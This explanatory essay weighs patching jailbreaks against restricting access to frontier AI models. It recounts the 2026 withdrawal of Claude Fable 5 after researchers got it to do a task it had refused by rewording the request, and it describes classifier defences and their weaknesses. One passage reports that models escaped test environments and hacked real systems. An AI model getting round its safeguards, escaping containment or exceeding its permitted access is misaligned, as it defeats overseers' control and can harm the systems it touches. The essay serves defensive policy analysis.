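# Patching Jailbreaks or Restricting Access to Frontier AI Models

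## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the ways a model can be released

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes against misuse, from training a model to refuse certain requests to restricting who may hold an account. No developer has made safeguards that can't be bypassed, so anyone who offers a powerful model to the public needs a policy for when someone bypasses them. The developer can keep the model running while it changes the safeguards, or take the model offline until the change is ready. It can also limit access to vetted users from the start. Governments took up the question in June 2026, when the US company Anthropic took its model Claude Fable 5 offline three days after launch, under a federal order that followed a report of a jailbreak.

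### Frontier models and dual use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract and debug a program. Developers get this breadth by training the model on a huge and varied dataset, which also gives it dangerous abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped prepare, gives the example that a model that has learned from virology papers may be better at helping with harmful biology. Developers can filter out such papers before training, which works to a degree. But filtering a huge dataset is expensive and error-prone, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context.

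Models also develop abilities that nobody aimed for. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described a test in which its newest models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. The models beat specialised protein models at this task, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for it. The company pointed out that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

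An ability is called dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. The overlap is even closer in computer security, where finding a flaw in a program is the first step to both repairing and exploiting it. Because removing the dangerous ability would also remove the useful one, developers mostly leave such abilities in the model and try to control what people can get out of it. Their concern is uplift, meaning whatever the model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

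### What counts as a jailbreak

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a jailbreak as a user wrapping a forbidden request in additional content so that the system answers where it would otherwise have refused. People still disagree about what counts as one. SecurityWeek, a trade news outlet, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of Fable 5 giving useful information on sensitive topics, including explosives. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards. By the ordinary definition, getting past a trained refusal is already a jailbreak, though how much it matters depends on what the model outputs.

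Three other kinds of failure often appear in the same news stories. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is usually the victim here. The underlying weakness is similar, though. ekr (2026) observes in a working draft on AI security policy that an attacker who can supply input to a model can trigger misbehaviour on purpose, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk entirely.

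Stealing a model's weights requires no clever prompting. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that weights are the settings a model learns during training. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines, beyond the developer's filters and logs, so the defence is to prevent theft through ordinary information security.

A model can also misbehave with no attacker present. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls that over the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards and how developers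 test them, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully developers train the model and how well they can see what is going on inside it. Vetting users helps a good deal against jailbreakers but little when a model misbehaves while working for an honest customer.

### One request, layer by layer

Most of the safeguards below depend on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can change the safeguards for all users at once. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't change or recall the downloaded copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can remove a model's built-in refusals using very little computing power.

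Suppose a user asks a hosted model to write ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment.

**Refusal training** takes place before a user sends a request. The developer trains the model on harmful requests, including disguised ones, until it declines them. But the model learns the line between what to refuse and what to answer from examples, and CNAS stresses that such a line is always an approximation. Some phrasings will fall on the wrong side of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the start of 2025, without protection beyond this training, Anthropic's system refused only 14% of a set of test jailbreaks.

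**The input classifier** checks the request when it arrives. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used this list to generate thousands of training examples. An input classifier should block a plain request for ransomware, but it can miss a request whose parts each look innocent, or one whose harmful meaning becomes clear only in the reply. A blocked request can still be passed to a weaker model instead of being refused. At launch, Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

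**The model's own answer** is the next point where the attempt can fail, because the model may still refuse, as it was trained to. Even if it complies, its answer may be poor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. This side effect helps defenders, but it is unreliable because the loss varied widely between techniques, and attackers will prefer the ones that weaken the model least.

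**The output classifier** checks the answer while the model is still producing it. In Sharma and colleagues' design, it estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that estimate passes a set threshold. Text already on the user's screen stays there. In one round of testing, an error in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged, which at first looked like a serious jailbreak. The classifier itself can miss a harmful answer that seems harmless without the question. Anthropic later replaced its separate input and output checks with a single check that reads the question and answer together. Successful attacks in human red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the safeguards) fell by more than half, but computation rose by 50%. Anthropic then added a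 lightweight first check on the model's internal computations, which sends only suspicious exchanges for closer inspection. This reduced the total extra computation to about 1%.

**Review of the logs** happens after the model has responded, so it cannot take back an answer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and its sister models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that are spread over many requests and that no single exchange would show. Bengio and colleagues caution that some forms of misuse are hard to detect even from a user's whole record.

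**An account ban**, the last step in the sequence, stops further use of that account. The user keeps whatever the model has already written, and may return under another name unless the developer checks identities.

Developers stack safeguards because they know that each layer misses some attacks. Engineers call this defence in depth, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid part of one slice covers the holes in the next. Extra layers help only to the extent that they miss different attacks, and two classifiers with similar training could well miss the same disguise. Encouragingly, in Anthropic's newer system, the check on the model's internal computations and the external classifier tended to catch different things. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the success rate of attacks across the industry was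 falling but still relatively high.

A developer can also make the classifiers stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that a disguised request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin causes more false positives, which are harmless requests from legitimate users that a safeguard blocks.

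### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak is a technique that unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Suppose a restaurant lets customers chat with an AI assistant that has the kitchen's recipes on file but is strictly forbidden to reveal them. A customer who finds a phrasing that gets the tomato soup recipe, but doesn't work for any other dish, has found a narrow jailbreak. If another customer finds an opening line that can be put before any question and gets any recipe on the menu, that jailbreak is universal. A competitor planning to copy the restaurant would need the universal jailbreak, but a diner who only wants to make the soup at home would not.

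The formal definition in Sharma and colleagues is stricter. A universal jailbreak must reliably bypass the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a given domain, and the answers must be detailed and specific. These conditions reflect what a person without expertise would need to make, say, a chemical weapon. The jailbreak must be reliable because a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. It must work on the vast majority of queries because the project has many steps, and a novice cannot fill the gaps that a narrow jailbreak leaves. The answers must be detailed and specific because general textbook knowledge is not enough to carry out a technical procedure. A jailbreak that meets these conditions in effect turns the model into one without safeguards.

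Anthropic invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions from a guarded model, and offered prizes of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no one got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants did extract some harmful information, but not enough to meet this standard.

This reasoning applies better to weapons of mass destruction than to hacking. A competent hacker can run a piece of code to see whether it works, so an unreliable technique is less of a handicap, and a single unknown flaw in widely used software may be enough for an attack. Anthropic acknowledges this in its draft scheme for grading jailbreaks, under which one sufficiently dangerous output can raise the grade even when the technique behind it is narrow. A technique's breadth is also different from its uplift, which is how much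 it helps an attacker. A very broad jailbreak provides almost no uplift if it yields only what is freely available from an older model.

### The range of release options

General release with patching is at the open end of the range. The developer makes the model available to anyone who signs up or pays, and responds to each jailbreak with a patch, a change to the safeguards that targets that technique. A patch to a hosted model reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't patch it or reverse the release, so the decision to publish the weights has to be right the first time.

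A more cautious developer can release the model to everyone with some of its abilities blocked. Anthropic released Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026, sending requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker model. It blocked almost all biology at first and narrowed the block in August, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users with no interest in biology.

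Restricted access means offering a model, or its riskier abilities, only to users the developer has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes its next model, which also has two configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

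Withdrawal means taking an already released model offline. It is the emergency measure, and Fable 5 stayed offline until the start of July. The last option is not to release a model at all. Johnson quotes a passage from late November 2026 in which Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

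Vetting can establish who a user is and whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, which a classifier cannot determine from a prompt. A hired security tester and a criminal may type the same request to break into the same kind of system. Anthropic says it expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". On this account, the block is broad because the company cannot yet check identities at scale.

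A developer can combine these options. Anthropic patches the safeguards on Fable and vets the users of Mythos. CNAS lists patching, identity checks and cutting off public access as progressively stronger responses as risk rises. Few people in the dispute want only one option. They disagree about how far a developer can safely rely on patching and how bad a jailbreak has to be before the public should lose access.

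## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

The US government and Anthropic had this disagreement in public in June 2026, over a research report that very few outsiders have read. The record consists mostly of Anthropic's statements and anonymous remarks to reporters by officials and company insiders. Both sides agree on the main events but disagree about what the government asked for on the day of the order and whether the jailbreak was dangerous at all.

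### The launch on 9 June

Fable 5 came from a line of models that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the general public. The first Mythos model, unveiled in April, could find unknown flaws in software that experts had studied for decades and combine them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms and later added about 40 more software companies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

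On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 had the same capabilities as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, which Anthropic warned at launch would probably not stop every jailbreak. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is easy to misread as saying that the model itself lacked those capabilities.

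It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says only that Anthropic told the government the planned date several times and nobody objected. No compulsory approval process existed. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show them a model up to 30 days before release. Its testing process was not due until 31 July, as the blogger thezvi notes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. But *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

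### What Amazon's researchers found

Within about two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities in a way that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the evening of 12 June, refers to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It omits the more worrying finding, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June, that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

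The fullest description by an outsider comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source software with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that test the repairs. She argues that nobody bypassed a guardrail, because the model was doing the defensive work it is meant to do. But she also reports that Fable 5 refused the task at first and complied when the researchers reworded it, which by the ordinary definition is a jailbreak, even if a mild one.

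Moussouris's independence matters because so few people have seen the paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Administration officials nevertheless regarded her as a partisan. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment, according to TechSpot. He and Moussouris both signed an open letter from security professionals against the order, so neither is neutral, but nobody seems to have disputed their account of the paper's contents.

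This kind of defensive work is still dual-use, and Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, grants that an attacker could in principle learn from the same output. He adds that the technique did not unlock the ability to autonomously combine several flaws into a complete attack, which had made Mythos notorious.

Officials described a much bigger problem. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios' sources spoke only of "portions" of Mythos. They said the other companies had called officials, but not that those companies had found anything themselves. Anthropic's understanding was that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If there was a second, more serious one, nobody has described it publicly.

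How the finding reached Washington is also uncertain. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and that the matter escalated almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a different account, from Politico, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model in the first place.

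Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later played down the call. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an unnamed official likewise said that the government ran its own tests. Neither official gave results. The order came about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, so any tests that the call prompted before the order must have been quick.

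### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's side says it first heard of a national-security threat in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. A company source told Axios that the caller allowed Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and gave no further details. An administration official told Axios that officials had by then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fox Business, an official claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

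The accounts may differ partly because they count from different starting points. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the call it describes and nearly three hours after a 90-minute deadline would have expired. That left time for hours of argument, and Politico's sources recalled Bessent telling Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. But Axios' official places the talks early on Friday, which contradicts a first contact at 1 p.m.

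Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable or Mythos to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Kessler confirmed in July that Commerce had not put the letter through the interagency review that an ordinary licence application gets.

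The government did not formally order a withdrawal, but it forced one in practice because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in. thezvi quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of a call that evening, in which Amodei objected that the company could no longer keep the model available and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." By about 10 p.m. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for everyone. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes developers whose automated work stopped mid-task and companies that rushed to switch to rival models.

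The jailbreak does not easily explain why the withdrawal included Mythos 5. The reported danger was that Fable 5 users might gain abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos customers, who already had them. thezvi made this objection at the time and argued that leaving Mythos available would at least have let Project Glasswing's defensive work continue. Defense One (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, were among those who lost access.

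### Sacks's account and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's lead on AI, gave the most detailed public statement of the government's case in a post on X on Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that someone trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or take the model down, and Amodei declined, saying it was not serious. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

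Sacks thought Anthropic was being inconsistent. He said the company had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. He also denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused contract terms on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, and he presented it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government.

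Sources close to Anthropic say the company never refused to fix anything. Fox Business' source says the first call included no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first said the jailbreak was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. Both accounts could be honest, since Anthropic may have thought there was nothing to fix and so not seen its answer as a refusal, while officials who wanted a fix did.

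Anthropic's public statement that evening supports this reading. The company complied with the order, but called the episode a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. It also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, although Anthropic had read a report that it took to be the basis of the order. The statement does not announce a patch for the technique.

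Anthropic, which had spent months warning about Mythos, wanted to keep Fable available because it considered this flaw minor. The administration, though generally hostile to AI regulation, wanted the model withdrawn until Anthropic had patched it. According to Sacks, the government would have accepted a patch without a withdrawal. But developers can't train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so if Anthropic's account of the deadline is right, its only real choice that afternoon was whether to withdraw the model voluntarily.

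They were also judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the technique had got out of the model, while the government looked at what the model could do if someone got further. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos. That helps explain why Anthropic failed to persuade the government by pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

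thezvi, who thought the order absurd on the facts, still wrote that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued afterwards. Officials might one day make such a request for a much better reason, and he wanted companies to be in the habit of complying. The cost of that rule is that any official with a weak case can switch off a product that very many people rely on, at least for a while. His own exception was for a case in which officials plainly knew there was no jailbreak and a voluntary withdrawal might become permanent.

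### The NSA and the China-linked group

Two further reports suggest that the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order. According to The Washington Post, whose reporting Herrera and Nolan summarise, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out because it was concerned about the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, which officials approved, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. If this is right, Amazon's finding gave the NSA an opportunity to get the controls it already wanted. The NSA has not confirmed this account.

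The other report, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), cited a single unnamed source who said the administration had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which organisation it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. In a summary a day later, Nolan wrote that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, a claim that does not appear in Albergotti's article.

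The source most likely had the Korean firm in mind. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic agreed that the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request, but said no threat had been necessary. Some news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Verge reported, according to thezvi, that the China story came from confusion with this earlier incident.

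This distinction matters when choosing between patching and restricting access, because a suspect customer on an approved list is a failure of vetting, which can happen no matter how good the public model's classifiers are.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence that the jailbreak was minor is a set of tests, published on 30 June, in which it gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the single exploit demonstration could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

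These results bear fairly directly on uplift, because an attacker gained nothing by getting exploit code from Fable 5 if a small older model can write the same code. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but the results are consistent with Moussouris' description of the material, since publicly known flaws and deliberately planted ones are about the easiest for a model to handle.

The comparison is also limited because a test that every model passes can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something easy, but the same technique might not have worked on something hard. thezvi compares the worry to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the problem is the escape. He doubts that anything escaped in this case, and proposes an experiment to settle the question. It would use valuable software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can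 exploit and the weaker models can't. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software through Fable 5, using Amazon's technique, while others tried with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the first attacker did better, that would show that the jailbreak gives uplift.

Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which is the right claim to make, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The government has published no example of Fable 5 doing something through this jailbreak that a weaker model could not. The gap in the government's evidence seems more serious, because the government wanted to withdraw a product from everyone.

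### The return of the models and the patch

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass, which many security experts believe no developer can currently build.

Only the outline of how the impasse ended is known. According to the official who spoke to Axios after the models returned, Anthropic presented the problem as already solved, with only fine-tuning left. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, said the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. Agency heads then gave their approval one by one.

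The restricted model, Mythos 5, came back first. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick lifted its licence requirement for a list of named organisations but kept the controls on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. At that point, the NSA and the Pentagon had not approved Fable 5, although other agencies had. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, nearly 19 days after it went offline. One of the conditions was that Anthropic commit to detecting and addressing security risks proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW describes.

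The patch is a new safety classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The lack of detail matters because an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in a hundred got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring makes that many attempts risky for the attacker, who would also gain little from an answer without useful detail.

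Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong about whether the technique could be blocked. She was less wrong about the effect on defenders, since the company concedes that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The official's account that CAISI rejected the first round of changes could also be true, because testers can think safeguards are very strong overall and still want one weakness fixed properly. Both accounts of CAISI's opinion are second-hand, one from the company it was testing and the other from an unnamed official.

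The episode shows that a developer can block a known technique on a hosted model, for all users, within three weeks. Nobody has said how much of that time went to training the classifier and how much to waiting for agencies to agree, so the technical work took at most 19 days and probably well under that.

The case offers little evidence on whether patching would have been enough without the withdrawal. Fable 5 was offline while Anthropic prepared the final fix, so nobody can count the attacks that a live model would have allowed in the meantime. If the flaws were as minor as Anthropic says, there might well have been none. The 99% figure measures the patch only against the technique it was built for. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much its testers varied the wording, and an attacker who learns that one technique is blocked will try another.

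## The argument that jailbreaks can be fixed like software bugs

For decades, software companies have released products with security flaws that they couldn't find in advance. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 1,630 such flaws in versions of the Firefox browser released between 2011 and 2020. An attacker could exploit all but two of them remotely and without logging in. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, kept the browser available throughout and fixed the flaws in new versions. If AI developers can treat jailbreaks the same way, they have little reason to take a model offline over one, and not much more reason to keep it from the public in the first place.

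In its strongest form, the argument has six premises:

1. A jailbreak is a separable defect, which the developer can repair without rebuilding the model.
2. Defenders learn of it early.
3. The developer can make a patch quickly, and the patch reaches every user.
4. The patch closes the hole at a tolerable cost to legitimate users.
5. Repeated patching makes further jailbreaks rarer, or more expensive to find.
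6. The harm that attackers do before the patch arrives is tolerable.

Some of these factors can make up for weakness in others. If each jailbreak does little harm, a developer can keep patching indefinitely, even if people never stop finding new ones. If a single jailbreak could help someone start an epidemic, the developer has to discover jailbreaks early and patch them quickly nearly every time.

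David Sacks, who gave the government's side of the Fable 5 dispute, said Anthropic was responsible for patching the jailbreak and, according to Tom's Hardware, saw the issue as easy to resolve. That commits him to something like the first and third premises. But he wanted the model offline until the patch was ready, so he did not accept the sixth, at least for a model he regarded as a cyberweapon. Anthropic accepted the sixth premise for narrow jailbreaks, and said its eventual patch worked but caused more false positives. The company doesn't expect ever to finish patching jailbreaks, because it thinks making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

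Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article for security practitioners, starts from that admission. It accepts that jailbreaks are permanent and recommends that companies sort them by severity and respond to them as they do to software flaws. This position is more modest than Sacks's, since a developer can manage a steady stream of jailbreaks without permanently eliminating any.

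### How a software flaw gets patched

Patching usually starts when a researcher privately tells the maintainers about a flaw, so that attackers don't learn of it before a fix exists. The maintainers reproduce the problem, change the code, and test that the change stops the attack without breaking anything else. Then they release a new version, generally with a public notice, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

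Almost all of these steps came under strain in October 2026 at PHP, a programming language used by some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, traces the trouble to flaws that had been in the code for more than a decade. Researchers noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at Calif, working with AI, built working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development.

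Checking such reports takes skilled people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that PHP relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors, one of whom reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the foundation said that a shortage of specialists and a practice of deciding by consensus had slowed work on one flaw for months. The project brought its release forward to 21 October after the flaws' identifiers leaked.

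InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. On release day, website operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed. Whittaker nevertheless judges that the web largely escaped a wave of mass hacks.

Two days after PHP's October release, another flaw that lets attackers run their own code became public. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that a fix was about to arrive. Arghire (2026) then reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the November release dealt with seven critical flaws, and that one of the problems was an incomplete fix from October.

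The maintainers' decision to leave the bugs alone was reasonable by the standards of 2024, but it went wrong because better tools made an unexploitable bug exploitable. An AI developer takes a similar risk by grading a jailbreak as minor because nobody can do much with the output.

### Whether patching uses up the supply of bugs

If a program contains a fixed number of flaws, every fix leaves fewer for attackers to find. The security engineer Eric Rescorla tested this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper. He thought people were already putting enormous effort into finding flaws, and one public database added 1,307 of them in 2002. By comparison, a PHP flaw that became public in late October 2026 was numbered CVE-2026-115560. The numbering restarts each year, so it gives a rough count of that year's flaws, though the count is somewhat too high because some numbers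 go unused.

Rescorla asked whether people find flaws in a program less often as it ages. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no reliable downward trend. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, which he knew would exaggerate the effect, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years. He could not rule out that patching had no effect on the supply of flaws, but he did not show that it had none. One of the systems had only 39 recorded flaws, and a sample that small could easily hide a modest decline.

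Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline in reports of old flaws. They objected that Rescorla's database didn't reliably record when a flaw had first appeared, so they worked it out by hand for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Of the 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two thirds of the old flaws had been found by the end.

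The decline was slow, however. Half of the reported old flaws took more than two and a half years to be found, in software whose developers were unusually careful. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could reflect people losing interest.

New code also brings new flaws. Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both, though the latest versions look safer than they are because people have had less time to examine them. Newly written code was not reliably safer than older code had been when it was new. The improvement came from removing flaws from code that stayed in use, and in OpenBSD 61% of the lines were unchanged after 7.5 years. AI models don't stay the same for that long. Anthropic described Fable 5's successor less than three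 months after launching Fable 5. Anthropic can carry classifiers and records of past attacks over to the new model, but that model may fail in new ways.

These studies count flaws that became public, but attackers also keep flaws to themselves. The research organisation RAND obtained rare data on 207 exploits, mostly for such secret flaws, from a private group whose work spanned 2002 to 2016. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* reports that a flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock. At that rate, an attacker with 100 secret flaws would lose about six a year, however diligently everyone patched the flaws they knew about.

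Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who puts the average life of a flaw lower, at nearer one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual, and that it shows how often flaws become public, which may differ from how often a rival finds them in secret. Even one year would give a capable attacker plenty of time to use a flaw.

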